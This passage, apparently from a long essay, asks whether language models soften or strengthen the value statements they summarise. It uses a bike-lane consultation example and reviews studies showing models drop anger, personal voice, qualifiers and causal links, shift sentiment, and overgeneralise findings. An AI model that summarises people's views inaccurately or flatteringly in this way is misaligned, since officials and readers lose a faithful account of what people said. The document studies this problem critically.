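> People keep saying nobody uses the lanes. I see forty bikes go past every morning before eight.

This is a sensible reply to the original comment. But if the summariser has rewritten that comment as a demand for fair spending on long-standing residents, the neighbour appears to be refuting something nobody said.

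This is one of Aikin and Casey's four signs that an iron man is fallacious. The others are that the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, that it would take too much time, and that it would encourage the speaker to keep arguing badly. These make sense in a classroom or on a comment thread full of trolls, but they are less useful to a summariser, because someone who responds to a consultation is entitled to have their view recorded even if it wastes other people's time. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), a later version of their argument, uses the difference between good and bad iron men to explain the limits of open-mindedness.

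A simpler objection may be enough for records of what people think. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) points out that a straw man is wrong because it misrepresents someone, not because the argument is weak. So people have grounds for complaint if you credit them with a strong argument they didn't make, but not if you report their weak argument accurately and then refute it.

### Finding the truth and finding out what people think

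The best-known attack on steelmanning rests on the same idea. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (ITT stands for Ideological Turing Test), Bensinger (2022) argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that people who steelman treat it as if they were sharing out points fairly between players. He thinks the word "charity" is even worse, because it blurs the difference between being friendly to someone and having accurate beliefs about them. He does want people to correct for a bias toward thinking too badly of their opponents, but not to think better of them than the evidence allows.

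Bensinger would rather people tried to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test, meaning that they describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly. He doesn't care whether they can imitate the person's way of speaking. Ignoring it is reasonable in a debate, but a summary of someone's values has to convey some of their tone.

He also quotes two people whose own arguments had been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found it unsatisfying to deal with steelman versions of his arguments, which he said rarely resembled his actual views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote that it is a falsehood to pretend someone has a good argument when they don't.

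A reply on the same forum, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), reverses Bensinger's title. Its author compares arguments to computer code. Programmers often accept a colleague's suggested change with improvements of their own, and nobody thinks this is rude. Similarly, he argues, if somebody makes a flawed criticism of your ideas, you should fix the flaw and see whether the repaired criticism works, because otherwise you learn nothing. He admits that he couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for believers in extrasensory perception, and says he is usually more interested in the world than in other people's ideas of it.

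This is a good defence of steelmanning for someone who wants to know whether a position is true. But for someone who has to record what other people think, those people's ideas are the subject being studied. One commenter on the reply made a similar distinction, writing that "steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people".

Defenders of steelmanning may accept that a stronger version is no longer the speaker's view. *in favor of steelmanning* gives the example of a friend who notices that you are sad and says you should get a dog. You don't much like dogs, so hearing how joyful they are doesn't persuade you. But the friend also mentions that a dog lies next to you and makes the house feel less empty, and you realize that you should get a cat. You have learned something useful from your friend, even though your friend did not recommend a cat. The post warns that nobody should expect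 a steelman to represent their views perfectly, and compares steelmen to fan fiction.

An official planning a city's streets needs to know both whether bike lanes are a good idea and what residents think of them. If there is a strong argument that the money should go to poorer residents first, she ought to hear it even if a summariser invented it, since an argument can be good without being attributed to the contributor.

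Attributing the stronger argument to the speakers makes it appear to have support that it doesn't have. If three hundred people write that nobody uses the lanes, the city has three hundred complaints about empty lanes, not three hundred supporters of a priority rule for transport spending. The Roman example illustrates the same problem. Smart people support higher benefits for the sake of equality, and the Roman might treat their agreement as evidence that higher benefits would please Annona. He might also conclude that his own values are much more popular than they are. An official could make a similar mistake after reading a thousand comments that a summariser had rewritten in her department's preferred terms.

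### Historians and the urge to tidy

Many historians of philosophy want to learn from dead philosophers as well as describe them, and they have argued about these two jobs for decades. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner attacked what he called the mythology of coherence, the assumption that a great writer must have had a consistent system. Historians who assume this treat any contradiction as a puzzle that a sufficiently sympathetic reader could solve. But people change their minds, and sometimes they contradict themselves without noticing. John Locke argued as a young man that rulers could impose forms of worship, and later became famous for defending toleration. A historian who reconciles the two positions will make Locke's thinking look more consistent than it was.

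Skinner also objected to historians who find modern doctrines in old books. Some had credited the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua with a view about the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after his death. Skinner's maxim was that nobody can be said to have meant something they could never be brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. He allowed that an observer may explain a person's behaviour better than the person can, but held that an explanation of what the person meant can't depend on concepts the person didn't have.

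The maxim rules out the Roman's reading, since no amount of discussion would bring the progressive to say that she had been thinking of Annona. It is less decisive about the bike-lane comment. The commenter has probably never used the phrase "equitable investment", but could understand the idea, and a patient planner might persuade them to accept it. It would then be unclear whether they were recognising what they had meant or changing their mind. Skinner's maxim can therefore be used to reject a summary but not to confirm one. Whether a contributor's approval is enough to confirm a summary is a separate problem.

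Yitzhak Melamed makes a different complaint in an essay about the "political domestication" of Spinoza. He thinks charitable interpreters tend to make past philosophers say what we already find reasonable. Spinoza defended the freedom to philosophise, so a modern liberal can easily feel at home with him. But he also held that a person's right extends as far as their power, that the sovereign should control public worship, and that women should not take part in government. Melamed thinks much of the value of reading such a philosopher comes from meeting a well-argued view that we don't share, which a charitable reader loses by removing the unfamiliar parts.

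Few contributors to a consultation have a view as well argued as Spinoza's. But a city that is about to dig up their street has even more reason than a historian to find out where they disagree with it.

### Sanewashing

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, journalists argued publicly about tidying up what people say. That September, at the Economic Club of New York, someone asked Donald Trump what legislation he would support to make childcare affordable. His answer wandered between subjects and named no legislation. He said that childcare was not very expensive compared with what tariffs would bring in. Some journalists reported that he had suggested tariffs could help with the cost of childcare. In *The New Republic* that same week, Parker Molloy had accused the press of turning Trump's incoherent remarks into ordinary policy statements. Critics called this sanewashing, and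 the childcare answer became a favourite example.

Members of a Reddit forum had already applied the word in 2020 to people on the left who explained that "defund the police" really meant something milder. In both cases, the complaint was that sympathetic or merely tidy-minded people had given the public a more sensible position than the one being advocated. Noahpinion uses the word for a steelman by someone who argues an opponent's case like a lawyer, without believing it.

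The reports about childcare weren't false, because Trump did talk about tariffs. Reporters can't print every speech in full, and readers want to know what a candidate proposes to do. But these reports hid the fact that he hadn't answered the question, and voters have good reason to care how a candidate thinks. Trump said his digressions were deliberate and called them "the weave", but voters could only judge that by seeing the digressions.

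This part of the objection applies only weakly to a consultation. Nobody is deciding whether to elect the bike-lane contributor, so if they had added two paragraphs about a parking ticket, a summariser could have cut most of them without misleading anybody. But the objection applies strongly when the muddle is part of the view. Someone who asks the council for lower taxes and more buses may want both. If a summariser writes that they want "better value from public transport", the summary resolves a conflict that the person has not resolved, and the council will wrongly think it knows which they would give up.

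### Which changes keep the bike-lane comment?

A summariser can test most changes to the comment by asking what would show that the contributor is wrong and what the city could do to satisfy them. If a change alters either answer, the official will reply to a view the contributor doesn't hold.

| The comment | A possible change | Does it keep the view? |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop putting in bike lanes" | "Opposes any more bike lanes" | Yes |
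| "Stop putting in bike lanes" | "Wants the city to pause until residents have had a say" | No. A public meeting might satisfy this person |
| "Nobody uses them" | "Few people use them" | Yes. Busy lanes would still prove the contributor wrong |
| "Nobody uses them" | Left out, because it is exaggerated | No. The official can no longer correct it |
| "The new people with money" | "Wealthy newcomers" | Yes |
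| "The new people with money" | "Higher-income districts" | No. A map of the lanes could now refute the claim |
| "I'm sick of being told how to live" | "Is fed up with being told how to live" | Yes |
| "I'm sick of being told how to live" | "Wants a bigger role in planning" | No. The contributor may want the planners to go away |

Several of the changes that fail would make the comment more persuasive. Leaving out "nobody uses them" removes its weakest claim, and a request for a pause sounds more reasonable than a demand to stop. A lawyer for the contributor might make both changes, but would normally ask the client first.

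The questions can miss a change in how strongly the speaker feels. "Objects to being told how to live" has the same content as "I'm sick of being told how to live", and the city could satisfy both complaints in the same way, but the official who reads the first version would learn less about how much the speaker minds.

Small connecting words can also change the view a summary reports. The comment never says "because", but it seems fair to write that the contributor opposes the lanes because nobody uses them and because they are for wealthy newcomers, since people who make a demand and then list complaints usually mean the complaints to support it. Writing "*mainly* because nobody uses them" would also rank the complaints. The official would then expect the contributor to drop the objection once the lanes filled up, when a lane full of wealthy newcomers might annoy the contributor more than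 an empty one.

Changes that build up gradually are the hardest to notice. "Nobody uses them" becomes "few people use them", then "usage is low", then "usage is too low to justify the cost", and finally "the money would do more good elsewhere". Each version looks like a light edit of the one before, but the last gives the contributor, who never mentioned cost, a position on the city's budget. A summariser who compares each draft only with the previous one may miss this, and so has to compare each one with the original comment.

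## Do language models smooth or strengthen what people write?

Researchers have compared thousands of texts with language models' versions of them, and the results mostly show smoothing. Models make people's writing more formal and less personal, and their summaries of angry texts are often less angry than the originals. There is less evidence that models change people's conclusions. Most of that evidence comes from editing, where someone asks a model to improve a text, so it may not fully apply to summaries.

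### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the second group, 28 used it lightly or not at all (it wrote less than 40% of their text) and 27 used it heavily.

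Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays fail to convey what their users thought. They may be right, but the trial can't establish this. It assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money have less to say about it, and so have more reason to let a model write for them. The initial questionnaire asked about AI and writing habits, not about money, so there is no record of what the heavy users thought before they started.

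The light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. This could mean that only heavy use changes an essay, or that people who have something to say don't use the model heavily.

The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. Their essays also relied on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew more on personal experience. One unaided writer admits to never having been very rich, then argues from the number of wealthy people who get divorced. Statistics might well support the same conclusion better, but they would not be that writer's reasons.

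Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar difference in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They took about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. The model reviews commented less on clarity and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the work. Their scores were slightly higher, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the study's abstract describes the gap as a full point. Because there were no human drafts of the model reviews to compare them with, the study shows that models tend to give different reasons from people, but not that they replaced any particular reviewer's reasons.

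### When the essay already exists

The second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem that people choose whether to use a model. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, and the students revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The essays are still value statements, although the topic was set.

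One student ended an essay by writing that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude wrote that America is not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and added "until we can implement them efficiently".

The revision reverses how the student weighed the two sides, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. It also drops "perhaps", which makes the student sound more certain, and adds a condition that a car company could try to meet. An official who read only the revised version could offer the student better cars, although the student's complaint was that the disadvantages were too great.

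In another essay, a student listed several objections to self-driving cars, such as losses for other industries and decisions the technology couldn't make, before concluding in favour of them. When asked for a general improvement, GPT-5 mini replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect. The revised essay still favours self-driving cars, but it no longer shows how much the student had considered and set aside.

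According to the paper, models often changed the students' conclusions, even when asked for only minimal or grammatical edits. The evidence is examples from a qualitative reading of the essays, which show that such changes happen but not how often.

The instructions also called for more than those labels suggest. The "minimal" instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which many people would take as permission to change every sentence. In the main comparison, the models correcting grammar also had the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so a model that changed the argument may have been following the expert's advice.

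### How far did the essays move?

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure how meaning changed across all the essays. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should be close together, so the distance between a draft and its revision gives a rough idea of how much the meaning changed. Researchers can also compare the directions in which different essays moved.

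The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions generally moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, into a part of the space where there had been no student essays.

The distance depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 mini shifted the essay by 0.051 when it had only the draft and a request to revise it for grammar, and by 0.240 when it had to rewrite the essay at a similar length. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shifts were 0.039 and 0.347. These results are fairly reassuring for someone who wants their spelling fixed, but less so for a contributor to a consultation, because a summary is nearly always a rewrite.

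Embeddings reflect a text's style and subject matter as well as the position it takes. A rewrite can therefore change an essay's embedding a lot without changing its position, and a small edit that reverses the conclusion may barely change the embedding.

The researchers also compared how often each word appeared before and after. Let *P* be the share of the draft taken up by each word, *Q* the same for the revision, and *M* the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far *P* and *Q* each are from that average:

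- *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)
- JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*)
- *D*(*P*‖*M*) = the sum, over all words *w*, of *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*))

The score is zero if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as they share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, the lowest among the models. When the models had to use the expert's comments to rewrite an essay at a similar length, their averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.62.

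So the models replaced far more of the students' vocabulary than the students did. But this measure ignores word order. "The lanes help newcomers, not residents" and "The lanes help residents, not newcomers" have a divergence of zero, even though they make opposite claims.

Pronouns fell by 40% to 60% in the models' general revisions, and by 31% to 56% under the "minimal" instruction. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Pronouns often show whose view a value statement expresses, even if a text can lose them and still make the same argument. For example, changing "I'm sick of being told how to live" to "excessive regulation of lifestyles is a concern" removes the indication that this is the speaker's own complaint.

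Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotion with a dictionary that links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative feeling. In the general revisions, the models raised the share of positive words by 37% to 54% and the share of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students changed both shares very little.

A text can become less personal and still score as more emotional. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, since pronouns and words like "the" carry no emotion, and removing them raises the share of everything else. The dictionary score also doesn't measure whether a writer is upset. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman", which GPT-5 mini changed to "the fatal Arizona collision". Both phrases contain a grim word, but GPT-5 mini's version leaves out the woman.

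### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested whether newer models preserve a writer's voice when told to. He used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times: once to improve it, once to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and once with an instruction simply to rewrite it.

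He tracked 13 features of style, such as sentence length, contractions and vocabulary variety. For each, he calculated Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a measure of how much the texts vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. The average effect was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Leaving out the word "improve" made almost no difference, so the changes weren't just a response to a hint that the stories needed work.

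Asking for the author's voice cut the average effect by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. Some features recovered much better than others.

| Feature | When asked to improve the story | When also asked to keep the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer | Close to the original level |
| Clauses about doing or perceiving something | Fewer | Close to the original level |
| Abstract nouns, such as "situation" | More | Effect smaller by about three quarters |
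| Emotional words | More | Effect smaller by about half |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | Effect smaller by only 10–15% |
| Causal words, such as "because" | Fewer | Still fewer |

Van Nuenen suggests that users can more easily stop a model from adding things than from removing them. The last row of the table is probably the biggest concern for anyone condensing value statements. People often use "because" to connect what they want with why they want it. If a summary includes both but drops the connection, an official reading it may not know that one was the reason for the other.

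The instruction could also backfire. One writer had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, explaining that they "genuinely love" to keep everyone around them happy. In Claude's version, which was supposed to preserve the voice, this became a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay. The new sentence is more literary and changes the motive, since someone who loves cheering people up might describe their values quite differently from someone who needs to.

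Most of these stories recount events, although some include value statements. They are useful here mainly because the models changed transcribed speech the most and formal recollections the least, at least in their use of contractions. If the same thing happens in consultations, people who write as they talk will lose more of their voice than people who already write formally.

Van Nuenen thinks the rewriting mainly changed form and left the content alone. The rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories. He measured this with the same embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues used for some of their evidence that meaning had changed. The two findings are compatible, since a text can move a noticeable distance and still be much closer to its original than an unrelated text is. But that is a low standard for a summary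 of someone's values, because a summary that said the bike-lane contributor wanted *more* lanes would probably meet it.

### Summaries that lose their anger

The largest of these studies on summaries tested web browsers. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. They had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise each article using the browser's own button, producing 41,331 summaries.

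The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to 2.3% of the others. Among the browsers, Edge reduced anger in 73% of cases, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%. The summaries toned down fear in 21.2% of the fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others. They also made 72.7% of the articles written in a personal tone more impersonal.

GPT-5.2 labelled the anger in each text as none, moderate or strong. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. That agreement is high enough to make a difference between 56% and 2% believable, though the exact figures could be some way off.

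Some of the anger may have disappeared because summaries are short. Xia and colleagues found less anger in the browsers' summaries than in the articles, but they didn't compare them with summaries written by people, and a hurried editor might also cut an angry quotation. So the study doesn't show that a model removes more anger than a person would.

Whether the loss is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Xia and colleagues treat less anger as an improvement, but acknowledge that it may hide how urgent the journalist thought an event was. News articles mostly report events and other people's opinions, so a reader who wants to know what happened may be better off without the journalist's anger, whereas the writer's anger in a consultation response is part of the information.

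A check for factual accuracy would not catch this, because a summary could score 100% while leaving out every sign that anyone was upset. The source articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted only 2.5%.

### What happens to reviews

Product reviews are closer to value statements, since reviewers say what they think of something and why. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in 21.86% of cases overall.

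Three of the models changed the category of between 14.5% and 16% of the reviews when summarizing them. The fourth, a small model called Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. The models therefore did not always improve people's opinions, and more often made the reviews sound indifferent than more enthusiastic.

News coverage of the research gave a different impression. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the published version, which included more models and found that 26.5% of the review summaries changed the sentiment of the original. It leads with an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or models' summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The article describes summary readers as 32% more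 likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points.

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, only about 1% to 2% of the review summaries changed in that way. The experiment shows that readers respond strongly when a summary badly misrepresents a review, but it provides little evidence of how the typical summary affects them.

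Alessa and colleagues also found that the summaries tended to resemble the beginning of a text more than its middle or end. By their measure, the imbalance between beginning and middle was pronounced in about 6% of summaries. Such summaries could underplay criticism when a review opens with praise and leaves the complaint for later, or when a consultation response begins by thanking the council for its hard work.

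These models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They are old, and most were small even at the time, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Claims that grow

A summary can strengthen a claim by leaving out its limits. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B stated results more broadly than the original texts in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. Compared directly with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

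The models tested dated from 2023 to early 2025. Later models may be better, although in the test the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones.

Value statements differ from scientific papers, but both can contain limits that a summary drops. The contributor who wrote about the hostel said "Don't put another one on Mill Street". Summarizing this as opposition to new hostels is the same kind of change as turning "this drug helped the patients in our trial" into "this drug helps patients". It presents a local objection as a position on housing policy, which the contributor may not hold.

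### Calmer and more partisan

These findings don't show a single tendency. Editing raised the share of both positive and negative words in the students' essays, while summarising made the news less angry. The studies differ in both task and measure. An editing model can add words, but a summarising model has to remove them. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words, whereas Xia and colleagues had a model judge how angry the whole text was. A report on a famine could contain many emotional words without being angry.

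Tone and opinion can also change in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues studied nearly seven million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier, to cancel out seasonal changes. They scored each comment's politics by how closely its phrases matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

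After the release, comments by people who leaned liberal became more liberal and comments by people who leaned conservative became more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments sit close to the middle, so Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and less hostile, but their levels of anger, fear, surprise and sadness hardly changed.

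People's comments became politer and more politically extreme, but the two changes happened mostly in different people, so they don't establish that ChatGPT caused both. The political shift was concentrated among people who seldom commented, whose writing also became longer and more predictable, as if a model had helped. Manners improved more clearly among frequent commenters, whose writing showed much less sign of a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that these frequent commenters were adapting to a more civil forum.

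Wang and colleagues inferred the use of models from the style of the comments and had no earlier drafts to compare them with. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about what a model does to a text than the comparisons of originals and revisions. It does show that a group's language can become more civil while its politics become more extreme, so politeness is not a reliable sign of moderation.

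The same applies to summaries of a single person's values. A summariser who wants to know whether a model has changed a statement has to measure its tone and its position separately. The bike-lane comment could change in either respect without changing in the other:

| | Tone kept | Tone softened |
|---|---|---|
| **Position kept** | "Wants the city to stop putting in bike lanes and is sick of being told how to live" | "Opposes further bike lanes and would prefer not to be told how to live" |
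| **Position changed** | "Is sick of the city putting in bike lanes without asking residents first" | "Would welcome more consultation about bike lanes" |

Both summaries on the left would pass a test for anger alone, including the one that turns a refusal into a demand for consultation. That summary might also pass a test for only whether the contributor was for or against the lanes, as might the softened version above it. Neither test alone would reliably identify the top left summary.

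None of the studies described here directly compares individual value statements with a model's summaries of them. The students' essays are the clearest value statements, but Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise them, not summarise them. Many of the Reddit comments are value statements too, but Wang and colleagues had no originals to compare them with. The browsers and the models in the review study did write summaries, but of news and shopping. It therefore seems likely that a model summarising the bike-lane comment would make it calmer, but it is much less certain how the summary would affect the contributor's position.

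## Why would a model improve a statement it was asked to summarise?

When an official asks for a summary of the bike-lane comment, a model might improve the comment because it treats people as more sensible than they are, because its training rewarded agreeable prose, because it learned to keep hostility out of its answers, or because its developer wants it to present views at their best. Researchers have tested the first explanation directly, but with gambles rather than opinions. The evidence for the others is more circumstantial.

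### Expecting people to make sense

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from early 2024 to predict the choices people had made between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems. They measured rationality by expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5, so by this standard you should take it over a certain $4, though plenty of people wouldn't.

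| | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | 1, by definition |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions came much closer to what a perfectly rational person would choose, and only somewhat closer to what people chose. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what the human participants had done. So the model could predict less rational choices, but didn't do so by default for people.

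A second experiment is closer to summarising, because the models had to work out what someone wanted from what they did. They read about 47 decisions, such as taking one sweet and giving up two others, and judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Psychologists often model this kind of inference in two steps. The first assumes that people usually pick the option they like best, where *U* is the total value a person places on what an option contains:

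- P(choosing option *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / the sum of exp(*U*) over all the options

The second uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice:

- P(likings, given the choice) ∝ P(the choice, given those likings) × P(those likings)

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of the 47 decisions correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from one such rational model and at 0.97 with the ranking people gave.

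A summariser could treat a comment the same way, by asking which values would make a sensible person write it. This resembles a principle of charity applied before looking at any evidence about the speaker. Davidson's interpreter also starts with a charitable assumption, but gives it up for a particular belief when the evidence goes against it. Grandy's interpreter expects ordinary mistakes from the start, which the models failed to do with the gambles.

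A summariser who expects good reasoning will tend to fill the gap between "nobody uses them" and "stop" with a principle about public spending. But the assumption of rationality gives no reason to choose a nice principle, since resentment of newcomers explains the comment at least as well as a concern for fairness does. In the second formula, a reader's preference for fairness must come from the last term, the guess about which values people are likely to have. The assumption of rationality could therefore explain why a summary makes the reasoning somewhat stronger, but it doesn't explain well why the anger is lost.

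It also doesn't explain why models would do this more than people do. Human readers made nearly the same inferences as GPT-4o in the second experiment, and earlier psychological research had found that people interpret others as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices between gambles, so their study can't show whether a human summariser would have done better. The study's tasks also involved gambles and sweets, which are very different from summarising a paragraph about bike lanes.

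Several later studies test something slightly different. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But these were the models' own answers, and a model could choose rationally while correctly predicting that people won't. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers* has the same limitation. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) is more relevant because it had models stand in for the human participants in business experiments on decisions such as how much stock to order. On average, the models came closer than people to the best decision, but they also reproduced some human biases, and GPT-4, a fairly old model, was among the most human-like. These studies don't settle whether the models of late 2026 still expect too much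 of people.

### What raters reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* that predicts their choices:

- P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

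Suppose that *a* is a summary saying the bike-lane contributor "would welcome more say", and *b* says the contributor "is sick of being told how to live". If 60% of raters prefer *a*, its score will be about 0.4 higher. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. If *β* is the weight of that penalty, the best the model can do is to change its odds of writing *a* rather than *b* like this:

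- new odds = old odds × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / *β*)

If the model used to write both summaries equally often and *β* is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. A three-to-two preference among raters for the softer summary would then lead the model to pick it over the other 98% of the time. This number is only an illustration, because real training stops short of this ideal and nobody trains a model on one comment, but it shows how a mild preference among raters could become a strong tendency in a model.

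Raters might prefer the softer summary if they judge mainly by how well it reads or don't look closely at the original. The person whose anger was left out is unlikely to be one of the raters. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users were satisfied with essays that had lost much of their voice, and a stranger would probably mind even less.

This explanation is still a conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that models overstate scientific results, similarly suggest in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that the people whose preferences shape a model may like answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. But they compared summaries with their sources and did not compare models trained on different ratings. They also found that asking for accuracy made overgeneralised conclusions nearly twice as likely. That is hard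 to explain by carelessness alone, but it doesn't show that raters are responsible.

The text a model learns from before raters are involved could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues point out that editing removes mistakes and bad logic from books, news articles and blog posts, so a model may learn that people argue better than they do. Chin-Yee similarly suggests that models may learn to overgeneralise from scientific writing, because experts often do so themselves. Peters adds that many of the papers in their study did not overgeneralise, but the summaries did. The models can't have copied the habit from those papers, though they could still have learned it from the many others in their training data.

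### Hostile words that belong to someone else

Imagine a much nastier comment about the hostel on Mill Street:

> You'll fill it with junkies. They're scum and I don't want them near my kids.

A summary might say that the contributor "is worried about children's safety near people with addictions". This omits the contributor's contempt, which the council needs to know about if it is thinking of inviting neighbours to meet the residents.

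Developers train models not to produce abuse, and the safest way for a model to comply is to avoid abusive words everywhere, including in reports of what somebody else said. A summariser can write "The contributor calls the residents scum" without insulting anyone, because the sentence accurately reports what the contributor said. A model that learned mainly which words to avoid, and less about who was speaking, would soften it.

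Developers have noticed part of the problem. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules for its models, lists one rule against hateful content directed at protected groups and another requiring models to comply with requests to transform sensitive content. Summarising the hostel comment would presumably count as transforming it. But a model that is allowed to summarise a comment isn't thereby required to keep its insults, so it could follow both rules and still turn "scum" into "people with addictions".

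Training a model to avoid divisive rhetoric could also lead it to soften divisive statements when it summarises them. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic has rewarded in training its Claude models since early 2024. In one of them, the model describes itself as not generating rhetoric that could "sow division". This is sensible when a model writes in its own voice, but a faithful summary of a divisive comment contains divisive rhetoric. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, says that training even a quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. If so, a habit learned from writing political arguments could spread to summarising them, though neither document reports a test of whether that happened.

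Refusals are easier to count than softened summaries. In Anthropic's political tests, Claude Opus 4.1 declined 5% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% and Meta's Llama 4 9%, while Grok 4 declined almost none. The request types Anthropic lists include essays, stories and jokes, but not summaries. A refusal would also do less damage in a consultation, because an official can see that a summary is missing, but nobody reading "worried about children's safety" can see that an insult has been left out.

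### What the developers' rules ask for

Under the constitution as it stood in June 2026, Claude was meant to "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". It was also meant to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones, and to give several perspectives where people lack a moral or factual consensus. This passage on politics includes no request to make the case in terms that holders of the view would recognise.

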